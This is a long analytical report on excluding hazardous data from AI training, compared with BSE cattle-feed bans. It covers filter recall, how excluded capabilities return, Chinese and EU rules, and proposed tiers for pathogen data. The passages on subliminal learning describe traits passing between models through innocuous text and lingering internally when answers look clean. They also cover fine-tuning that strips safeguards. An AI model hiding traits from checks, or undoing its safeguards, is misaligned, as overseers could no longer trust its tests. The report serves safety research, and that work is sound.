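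However, the threshold falls as models grow, so a residue too small for a 7-billion-parameter model to learn from might be enough for a much larger one. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford found that the benefit of filtering grew with model size, which suggests that they don't, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, but the falling threshold suggests that they eventually might.

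### A worked example of residue

Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains a trillion tokens and that 0.1 percent of them belong to a hazardous category. That is a billion tokens. A filter with 99 percent recall removes 990 million of these and leaves 10 million. In general, if the corpus has *N* tokens, the category's share is *c* and the filter's recall is *r*, the residue is

*N* × *c* × (1 − *r*).

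The table shows what happens if the corpus doubles or the recall changes.

| Tokens in corpus | Hazardous tokens before filtering | Recall (%) | Residue | Share of filtered corpus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 99 | 10 million | 0.001 |
| 2 trillion | 2 billion | 99 | 20 million | 0.001 |
| 2 trillion | 2 billion | 99.5 | 10 million | 0.0005 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 98 | 20 million | 0.002 |

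Doubling the corpus doubles the number of hazardous documents the filter misses but leaves their share of the corpus unchanged. The same filter is still good enough if that share determines what the model learns. If the number does, the developer has to raise the filter's recall from 99 to 99.5 percent to keep the number constant, or to 99.9 percent for a corpus ten times the original size.

The last row shows why small errors in measuring recall matter. A filter with 98 percent recall leaves twice as much hazardous material as one with 99 percent, and a developer who knows the recall only to within a percentage point cannot tell the two apart. The test set of O'Brien and colleagues contained about 11,000 hazardous documents, enough to distinguish 98 from 99 percent, but only if web pages resemble the test documents.

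Ten million tokens is about 8,000 documents of the average length in their main corpus. That is far more than the 250 poisoned documents, but those all taught the same thing, and a model may learn little from 8,000 documents that each cover a different subject. It may learn a few pages well if the documents are thousands of paraphrases of those pages, which exact deduplication would not remove. A developer can therefore tell little about the danger from the total number of missed tokens without also knowing how repetitive they are.

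Gradient masking would reduce the effect of the data left behind if it worked as well on a large model as on a small one. At a leakage of 0.7 percent, 10 million missed tokens would affect the model about as much as 67,000 tokens would without masking. But nobody has shown that leakage measured on children's stories applies to a trillion tokens of web text.

### What over-removal costs

A developer can raise recall by removing more text, but much of that text is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42 percent of the main corpus with the word list alone, but 0.94 percent when they added the classifier and discarded only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the word list removed were harmless. In the trillion-token example, removing 8.42 percent of the corpus would discard about 84 tokens of other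 text for each hazardous one.

The models seem to have lost little from this, probably because the web contains plenty of other text. The loss is easier to see in related subjects. Shilov and colleagues compared two filters on Wikipedia. One removed articles on biology, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment, since these were the most likely to contain some biology. The wider filter reduced the model's knowledge of biology further, but it disproportionately reduced its knowledge of the three related subjects. Both filtered models were slightly better at history, geography and culture than the unfiltered one, because they spent more of their training on those subjects.

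A model can therefore score well on average in general tests but still be less useful to the people who most need the neighbouring knowledge, such as doctors or chemists. The loss could be greater where dangerous and useful skills overlap closely. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking and defensive cybersecurity, and it is still unclear whether filtering can limit one without limiting the other.

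Image filtering can partly avoid the problem, because some kinds of content contribute much more than others. In the unmodified corpus that Friedrich and colleagues used, weapons made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points by which the corpus raised the rate of unsafe pictures. Nudity made up 27.9 percent and accounted for 1.8 points. A developer who could remove only some of the images would do better to start with nudity.

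In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) raise a more general objection to removing data. They studied quality filters, which remove far more than a hazard filter does. In their experiment, one popular series of filters kept only 2.1 percent of the raw web text, and a filter for English alone kept 28.2 percent.

Filtered text worked better for small models and short training runs. But when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, unfiltered text worked better than the output of any of the five filters tested. Large models even benefited from additional documents whose words the researchers had shuffled randomly. Based on further experiments, the researchers predict that using no filter could become the best choice for a pool of 240 trillion tokens at around 10^30 computing operations, about 30 million times what O'Brien and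 colleagues needed to train one of their models.

Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text and performed on common benchmarks. They did not measure what hazardous knowledge the models gained, so the argument does not justify keeping hazardous data. It does suggest that harmless text lost to a hazard filter will become more valuable as computation becomes cheaper and good data scarcer. Their result with shuffled words also suggests that a large model may learn something from a hazardous page even if the page is garbled or badly formatted.

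Dropping quality filters would also make hazard filtering harder. O'Brien and colleagues applied their word list only to English text that had already passed a quality filter. On the raw web, a hazard filter would have to search perhaps fifty tokens for every one that a quality filter would have kept, and most of that text would be in other languages or too messy to resemble the filter's training examples.

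## Experiments in which an excluded capability returns by another route

Even if a filter removed all the hazardous data, the model could still gain the capability the developer wanted to exclude. It might infer the missing knowledge from permitted data or get it from a user's prompt. Someone might add the capability through further training, or the model's training data might include text written by another model that had it.

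Only some of these routes involve contamination, in which excluded material or something derived from it gets into the training data by accident. A stricter ban helps only against contamination.

| Route | Is it contamination? | Would a stricter filter help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model combines permitted material | No | Only if it also removed the permitted material |
| A user or search tool supplies the material | No | No |
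| Somebody trains the finished model further | Only if excluded material gets into the developer's own later data | It can keep that data clean, but cannot control what other people do |
| The model learns from another model's output | Yes, if the other model had the capability | Sometimes only if it excludes text by its source |

### Combining permitted material

Friedrich and colleagues filtered unsafe images out of an image generator's training data, but it still produced unsafe pictures 16.6 percent of the time. Their classifier might have missed some unsafe images, so they used three other classifiers to check the 7.85 million that remained. At least two of the three flagged only 1.0 percent of those images as unsafe.

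Friedrich and colleagues consider the share of missed unsafe images far too small to explain the result. But in the same study, a corpus with 1.2 percent unsafe images raised the rate by 4.1 points, so a similar share of missed images could account for several of the 16.6 points.

Their next test is more convincing. They rebuilt the corpus using only images that all four classifiers called safe, and trained a new model on it. This removed another 14.7 percent of the images, but the new model's rate of unsafe pictures fell only to 13.6 percent, so missed images seem to explain about three percentage points. They could explain the rest only if all four classifiers had missed the same images.

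The original corpus consisted of images made by other AI models, so the researchers also trained a model on 1.49 million real images from the web. The rate rose to 23.1 percent, so artificial images were not the cause. However, the researchers filtered the real images with only one classifier, and images it missed may explain more of the 23.1 percent than of the 13.6 percent.

Part of the remaining risk came from the text encoder, a ready-made component that converts the prompt into numbers for the image generator. The rate was 14.7 percent with a standard encoder called CLIP and 9.6 percent with a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to disregard unsafe content. A developer who filters only the images can therefore leave some of the risk in a component that somebody else trained.

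Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator probably composes unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. A model trained on many pictures of people and knives may be able to draw a stabbing without training on a picture of one. The differences between categories fit this explanation. Nudity and sexual content became more common as the unsafe share of the corpus rose, but hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with that share. A model may need examples to draw nudity, but it could assemble a hateful scene from ordinary objects. The evidence is indirect, since nobody identified which safe images the model had combined.

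A language model might similarly infer a censored fact from hints scattered across permitted documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with harmless facts. The researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on roughly 5,000 statements per city, giving its distance and direction from known places. No single statement revealed which city it was. The trained models still answered questions about the country, the city and its food correctly more often than a baseline, without seeing the statements again.

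GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. Both models are now old, so current ones may be considerably better at inferring hidden facts. But the ability was unreliable, especially when the hidden fact was complex. The experiment also made the inference unusually easy, because thousands of simple statements pointed to one fact, whereas a web corpus would contain fewer and messier hints about a dangerous technique.

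The filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence that models of their size do not infer the excluded knowledge from the data left after filtering. The models scored about chance when judging each answer separately, even though that data still contained a lot of science. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter.

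### Supplying the material at the time of use

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous knowledge given to them in the prompt. They had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. One version of the test showed the models only the question, while the other also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

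When given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well. This is unsurprising, because filtering had left the models able to read, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that this problem would remain even if a developer could remove the knowledge exactly, because a prompt can supply it again.

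It is less clear how much this helps someone with bad intentions. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the material with a search tool can also read it without the model. That argument is good for simple facts like those in the test, but weaker if the person needs the model to explain or combine many technical papers, which the test did not measure.

Some safeguards applied after training can limit this route. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. It made models less likely to answer the biology questions correctly, even when the abstract was in the prompt. However, no model that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with access to the abstracts.

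Preventing a model from using supplied information also has a drawback, since people often need a model to work with their own documents. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that leading methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often stop it from using the correct answer even when the prompt supplies it. The researchers treated this as a defect and modified the methods to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who controls access to a filtered model could take advantage of its ability to use supplied information by giving only trusted users a database of restricted material.

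### Training the finished model further

Filtering may make it harder to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as well as unfiltered models with safeguards added after training. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data.

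Other experiments found much less resistance. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after only about 100,000 tokens. The two results are not directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could answer specific questions. A model can probably improve its predictions quickly by picking up a field's vocabulary and style, but it has to be trained on individual facts to learn them.

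*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering could also be reversed at relatively low cost in models trained on protein sequences. The researchers withheld the models, the removed data and the fine-tuning code, and called for other safeguards, such as access controls on models and data. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that even complete filtering does not guarantee slow relearning. Their tests suggest that filtering may explain little of the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured.

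A better filter would not stop somebody from deliberately adding the missing material to a finished model, so the developer's filter has not failed when this happens. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning laborious enough.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model's output less safe. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. Every model then produced more unsafe pictures. For the model trained on the filtered corpus, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, which is higher than the 20.6 percent that the model trained on the unmodified corpus had produced before fine-tuning. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the models with the least and most contaminated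 corpora shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

The new pictures were safe, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, so the models followed unsafe prompts more successfully.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no such effect in language models. When they fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, the models' knowledge of hazardous biology did not improve. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking in an unfiltered model. The two studies may differ because an image generator can draw many unsafe scenes with general skills, whereas a language model cannot recall a biological fact it never learned.

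### Learning from another model's output

A classifier may catch text from another model that openly discusses an excluded subject. But a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a trait can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers, and credits Cloud and colleagues with demonstrating this. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains words, then train a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers. When they ask the student to choose an animal, it names owls far more often than the original model does.

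In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect occurred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or behaved very similarly. According to Vo and colleagues, later research found that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between different kinds of model.

The effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged, and not when they adjusted the whole model. The effect also weakened when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the training instructions and 12.9 percent without them, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model.

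These limits suggest that subliminal learning is a small risk when a developer trains a model from scratch on filtered data. Such training adjusts the whole model, and the new model usually shares no base with the unfiltered models whose output it is trained on.

A preference for an animal is also weak evidence about excluded knowledge, because a simple prompt can produce the same preference. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) therefore taught the teacher to predict the output of a small, randomly generated neural network, a skill the student could not already have. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answered unrelated questions, and the researchers removed anything containing digits or task-related words.

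The student's predictions accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the network's output, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a simple linear formula. The student achieved this only when trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the text learned the correct answer format but accounted for none of the variation. Web text does not come with such probabilities, so this experiment is more relevant to deliberately training one model to imitate another than to training on web text.

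Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model only on the text of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student already had some ability to count letters. Its accuracy rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent, and to 59.8 percent in a modified version of the experiment. If the same is true of hazardous skills, a model whose training data was imperfectly filtered might regain more of a capability than one whose data was perfectly filtered.

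*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire both the teacher's trait and related ones. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the research beyond language models. It also describes earlier evidence that a trait passes mainly through a few tokens that a teacher with a different trait would have predicted differently. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly prevents the transfer, but to find them, a developer would need to know which trait to look for.

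A stricter content filter would not help, because the text contains nothing about the trait. The developer would have to exclude text by its source, for example everything written by models known to have the capability. This would be a category ban, like the one on mammalian protein in cattle feed. Such a rule would be easier to apply to text the developer generates than to web pages, whose publishers often do not say whether a model wrote them.

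### Models trained on their own output

Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models resembles feeding cattle to cattle. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, named the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, "by analogy to mad cow disease". They trained successive generations of image generators in three ways:

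- only on images from earlier generations
- on those images plus a fixed set of real ones
- on those images plus new real ones each time

Without enough new real images in each generation, the pictures became worse or less varied. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes faces that developed grid-like scars or came to resemble the same person. In one series, all the handwritten numerals were illegible by the twentieth generation.

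MAD resembles BSE in its recycling but not in its cause. BSE spreads through feed only if an infected animal goes into it, whereas MAD can develop from harmless images because each generation of models adds its own errors and loses some variety. The remedy is therefore to add or keep real data instead of removing something hazardous. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises mathematical results showing that models collapse if synthetic data replaces the previous data in each round, but not if it is added to the accumulated data.

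Model autophagy disorder (MAD), the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model-generated data, is also unlikely to restore an excluded capability. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), these models lose performance on rare subjects early. A hazardous subject would be rare if only a small residue of it remained in the training data.

A particular trait could still persist or grow stronger over the generations. Vo and colleagues tested this by running the owl experiment for ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. After the first step, the rate fell by about 10 percent per generation on average. The researchers had chosen two of the three starting models because they produced plenty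 of usable data, so the trait might fade faster in a typical series.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default instructions, the tenth student model never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed traces of the trait. A developer who tested only its answers could have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied seven traits, including flattery and hostility to humans, in text that could express them openly. The traits usually held steady or faded. When models learned from documents written by their predecessors, a trait grew substantially stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Stronger traits generally came with less coherent writing, which would make the problem easier to notice.

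Traits did grow reliably when preference training taught each new model to favour its predecessor's answers over the original model's. The growth continued when each round of training started from the previous model, but mostly disappeared when the researchers restarted from the original model each time.

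## Rules and proposals that exclude data categories from training

Governments imposed the feed bans by law, but most of the training-data exclusions described so far were choices by individual researchers or companies. China has the most specific general rule, a national standard that limits the percentage of forbidden content a source may contain. The European Union mainly requires developers to describe what they did about such content. Some developers have voluntarily excluded data on dangerous pathogens, and researchers have proposed controls on such data that no government is known to have adopted.

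### China's limit of 5 percent per source

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is for companies that offer generative AI to the public, mainly those whose services could shape public opinion. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory, but officials can use it when a company registers a service, so a company that ignores it may have trouble registering.

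The standard is meant to keep out "illegal and unhealthy" information, which it divides into 29 types. These include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. None of the 29 names weapons or pathogens, although a text on either might count as a danger to national security.

A developer has to check its data at three points:

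1. Before collecting data from a source, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, the developer samples what it actually obtained from each source. If more than 5 percent is illegal or unhealthy, none of that source's data may go into training.
3. The developer then filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods.

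A source can meet the limit and still contain a great deal of forbidden content. For example, if a website had a million pages and exactly 5 percent of them were illegal, a developer would be allowed to collect the whole site and would have to rely on the filter to remove the 50,000 illegal pages.

The result also depends on what counts as one source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. If a dataset combines 100 websites of equal size and four of them contain only illegal pages, the dataset as a single source is 4 percent illegal and passes, although each of the four sites would fail on its own.

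The standard is much stricter about data that people label by hand to teach a model particular tasks. If a manual check of a sample finds any illegal or unhealthy content, the developer has to discard the whole batch. This is more practical with labelled data, which developers can have made again, than with billions of web pages.

Companies may not use data they buy unless they have a contract and the seller's assurances about its source and safety. When a dataset consists of links, the developer must treat whatever it downloads through them as data it collected itself. A Chinese company using a list like LAION-5B would therefore need collection records for the images as well as a licence for the list.

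### What a passing corpus may contain

An appendix to the standard describes how to assess the filtered data. For each type of data, such as text or images, an assessor examines at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 percent of them must be clean. The assessor also runs keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools over at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent must be clean.

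A filter does not have to be very accurate to meet these rates. If every source were exactly at the 5 percent limit, removing about 61 percent of the forbidden items would make the remaining data 98 percent clean, and removing about 21 percent would make it 96 percent clean. By comparison, the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in its test set.

The automated check may be even easier to pass, because the appendix does not require the assessor to use a different classifier from the one that filtered the data. If the assessor uses the same classifier with the same settings, the classifier will already have removed everything it would flag. The manual check doesn't have this weakness.

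The pass rates do little to exclude content that is rare. O'Brien and colleagues removed only 0.94 percent of their main corpus using a word list and classifier together. If hazardous biology had been the only forbidden content, the corpus would probably have met both Chinese rates without filtering. LAION-5B would also have passed easily if abuse images had been the only forbidden content, since known ones made up about one in 2.6 million of its links.

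A manual sample of 4,000 may not even contain an example of a rare category. If one item in 10,000 belongs to it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^4,000,

or about 33 percent. Finding one would not fail the corpus either, because up to 160 of the 4,000 items may be bad. The sample is large enough to measure a common kind of content. A corpus with 5 percent forbidden items would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing.

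### How the final text differs from the draft

The May 2024 draft, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), already contained the 5 percent limit, the checks before and after collection, and the pass rates of 96 and 98 percent. The final text mostly changes how companies and assessors apply these requirements.

| Subject | Draft of May 2024 | Final text |
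|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "source" | No definition | A domain name, data provider, open dataset or similar |
| Method for checking a source | Not specified | Random sampling by hand, with keywords, with a classifier or by other means |
| Manual check of filtered data | 4,000 items from all the data | 4,000 items of each type of data |
| Review of the source checks | None | The assessor verifies at least 10 percent of the records of each check |
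| Share of sampled model answers that must be acceptable | 90 percent, in the appendix | 90 percent, in the main text |
| Copyright | Identify the main risks before training and do not use infringing data | Do not infringe copyright |

Most of these changes make the rule harder to evade. Under the draft, a company with a nearly all-text corpus could have passed the manual check with hardly any images in its sample. The definition of a source is less helpful, because it lets a developer treat a huge dataset as one source. On copyright, the final text drops the explicit duty to look for problems before training but adds a procedure for assessing how a company manages the risk.

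Both versions put the 5 percent limit and the duty to filter in the main text, but the 96 and 98 percent rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The rates are therefore a suggested way to demonstrate compliance.

Little is known about enforcement. Companies can assess themselves, and regulators or outside assessors can use the same methods. A company that misses any expected result on an item is "non-compliant" on that item, but the standard is only recommended and carries no fine of its own. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Baidu, DeepSeek and units of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the standard. Their involvement may have kept the limits practical or produced limits that the companies already met.

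A companion standard covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning. China finalised it in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text when it published its translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the final version set stricter limits.

### Duties in the European Union, the United States and Britain

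The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Developers use one section to describe in general terms how they tried to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, for example with blocklists, keywords or classifiers. The template sets no limit on how much of this content may remain and does not require developers to report how often their filters were wrong. A paragraph as vague as the one Reflection AI published about harmful content in its corpus might well meet the template's requirements.

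The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these companies. Those that sign its copyright chapter promise not to crawl websites that European courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. Like the Chinese limit, this rule applies to sources, but it excludes a listed site completely and doesn't require the developer to measure anything. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, mentions filtering training data only as one example of how a company might reduce a serious risk, so a company can choose other safeguards.

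Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act, which gives them a reason to publish the summary. But the Act has no general rule against training on hazardous biology, for instance.

In the United States and Britain, the clearest binding exclusion is the criminal law on child sexual abuse images, which covers a training corpus just as it covers any other collection. The law does not permit any percentage of such images, but in both countries, someone who did not know about an image and had no reason to suspect it was there would generally not be guilty of possessing it. The law does not specify how a developer should search for the images. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, but this rule does not require them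 to remove anything.

At the end of 2025, there was still no federal guidance on pathogen data. Pannu (2025), a physician who studies biosecurity at Johns Hopkins University, told a congressional subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that no government-backed expert panel had advised developers on which data were of concern. Pannu added that companies could report their safety tests to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but that no federal law required them to. Five months later, Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, still described federal biological data as "fragmented, siloed, and ungoverned" and proposed a unified system of access tiers.

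All of Us, an American federal health study, restricts AI training on its data to protect participants' privacy. Approved researchers can analyse participants' records and genomes on the programme's own computers. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the programme did not allow anyone to train outside models on the data, and researchers who built a model inside the system could not take it out.

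### The viruses left out of ESM3 and Evo 2

Without official guidance, some developers of biological models decided for themselves what to exclude. EvolutionaryScale makes ESM3, a model that designs proteins. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the company trained the openly released version on data from which it had removed viral sequences and those of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law restricts most tightly.

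Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA) from all domains of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. They kept viruses that infect bacteria.

Both models were poor at tasks involving the missing viruses. Pannu, who took part in the Evo 2 work, said in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Evo 2's performance on such tasks was "effectively random".

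The evidence from ESM3 is better in one respect, because EvolutionaryScale trained versions with and without the viral data and compared them on the same tasks. The filtered version did noticeably worse. The Evo 2 team had no unfiltered model for comparison, so some of Evo 2's weakness could have other causes. Viral proteins seem to be difficult for such models in general. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* used an older protein model to predict the effects of mutations in 41 viral and 33 cellular datasets, and the model's predictions were systematically worse for the viral ones. Evo 2 works with DNA instead of protein sequences, so this result is only a reason for caution.

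Other people could also undo the exclusion. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe an experiment in which some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses that they had held back, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus can escape immunity.

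The developers of Protein Set Transformer, a model for studying viruses, instead kept human viruses in their training data and judged the risk low. One of their reasons was that only 0.2 percent of the viruses in the data infect humans. Each team may have been right about its own model, but there was no agreed standard for checking either decision.

### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most dangerous data before any developer can download it. At a conference workshop in 2025, they proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what a model could be expected to learn from it. They posted the paper online in February 2026.

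| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed accounts, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a secure environment |
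| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with additional safeguards |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they can run programs on the data but not download it. Only results that pass a security check could leave. The system would also block the export of models trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale AI training might need special computing clusters.

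A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new, independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal. The rules would also bind private laboratories, unlike the biosafety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which apply only to institutions that accept its grants.

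Under the proposal, the board would define which virus families, types of data and quantities belong at each level. There is no equivalent of the Chinese 5 percent limit. Bloomfield and colleagues do not propose specific penalties for breaking the rules.

The controls would cover only newly created data. This limitation is partly unavoidable, because nobody can recall data that is already on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out. But it is serious, because the viral sequences that the ESM3 and Evo 2 developers left out of their training data would stay public, and anyone could use them to fine-tune a model.

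Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the greatest danger comes from functional data, such as measurements of how particular mutations affect the spread of a virus. Producing this data takes expert staff and expensive laboratory work, so controls would need to cover relatively few places. Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, guessed in the podcast interview that about 99 percent of biological data would remain at level 0. The controls at levels 3 and 4 might affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer. These estimates are informal because nobody keeps a comprehensive record of such datasets.

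The assumption about functional data could be wrong. Some models already predict how well viruses will reproduce from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from large amounts of ordinary sequence data. They also say the system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because open data crosses borders easily.

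### Whether anyone can pick out the risky data

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argued in their 2025 report that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent risky predictions but preserve related useful ones. This is because it is hard to determine which features of the data lead a model to make a prediction. For example, a developer might want a model that can't predict what would make a virus more virulent but can still predict whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. To be sure of preventing the first prediction, the developer would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research.

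Bloomfield and colleagues classify whole types of data, not individual data points, and present the levels as hypotheses for others to test. The results from ESM3 and Evo 2 partly support them, since removing a large category of data seemed to weaken the related abilities. But the developers removed the kind of large category that worried the National Academies, and their results do not show that a narrower exclusion could block the dangerous predictions and leave the useful ones intact.

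The stronger reply is that controlled access makes it less important to separate the two. A publicly available model might be poor at predicting anything about human viruses, but approved scientists could still train another model on the restricted data to design vaccines. The main drawback would then be delay and paperwork, which could be considerable. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

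*Responsible AI in biotechnology* describes a different concern, that excluding pathogen data may do little to limit dangerous abilities because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Evo 2's weakness on human viruses is evidence against the strongest form of this argument. However, the developers tested only one model on a limited set of tasks, and a later model might infer more from the remaining data.

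Delay would do the most harm during an outbreak, when scientists need to share data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want governments to lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports the general approach but questions whether officials could make this exception quickly enough. Scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells, and vaccine designers were using the results. Some of that research might have belonged at level 3 or 4. Before anyone knew that the outbreak would become a pandemic, an expert panel would have had to decide whether to release it.

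## Where feed and training data are alike and where they differ

The history of the feed bans suggests a simple argument about excluding categories of data from AI training:

1. The feed bans leaked because mills, trucks and farms handled banned and permitted material together.
2. Developers also produce training data in shared pipelines.
3. Bans on categories of data will therefore leak too.
4. The remedies that worked for feed will work for data.

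Data bans do leak, but it doesn't follow that the same remedies will work.

### From leaks to remedies

Much of the contamination of British cattle feed before 1996 happened because the same mills also made feed for other animals, but cleaner mills would not have stopped farmers from using up old stocks or firms from deliberately breaking the law.

Like feed, training data moves through shared pipelines. Developers reuse one another's corpora, quality filters and text encoders, along with any faults in them. But hazardous material enters feed and data differently. Meat and bone meal reached a mill as a separate ingredient with its own invoice, and the mill had to keep it out of the cattle feed. A web crawl collects hazardous pages together with everything else, so the developer first has to find them. This is more like cutting the spinal cord out of a carcass than cleaning a feed mixer. Data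 that a developer buys or generates is closer to an ingredient at a mill, because the developer knows where it came from.

Audits of training corpora and tests of data filters are the best evidence that some hazardous data gets through data bans, and the feed bans add little to that evidence.

Whether a BSE remedy would work for training data depends on why it worked for feed. A total ban on meat and bone meal was possible because mills could use other protein instead. A developer who wants a model to know biology can't replace the biology papers, and other people will keep publishing pages about pathogens. Removing the riskiest tissues worked because most of the infectivity was in a few organs that slaughterhouse workers could easily find. Dangerous knowledge may not be so concentrated, and experts disagree about whether anyone can identify the risky data in advance.

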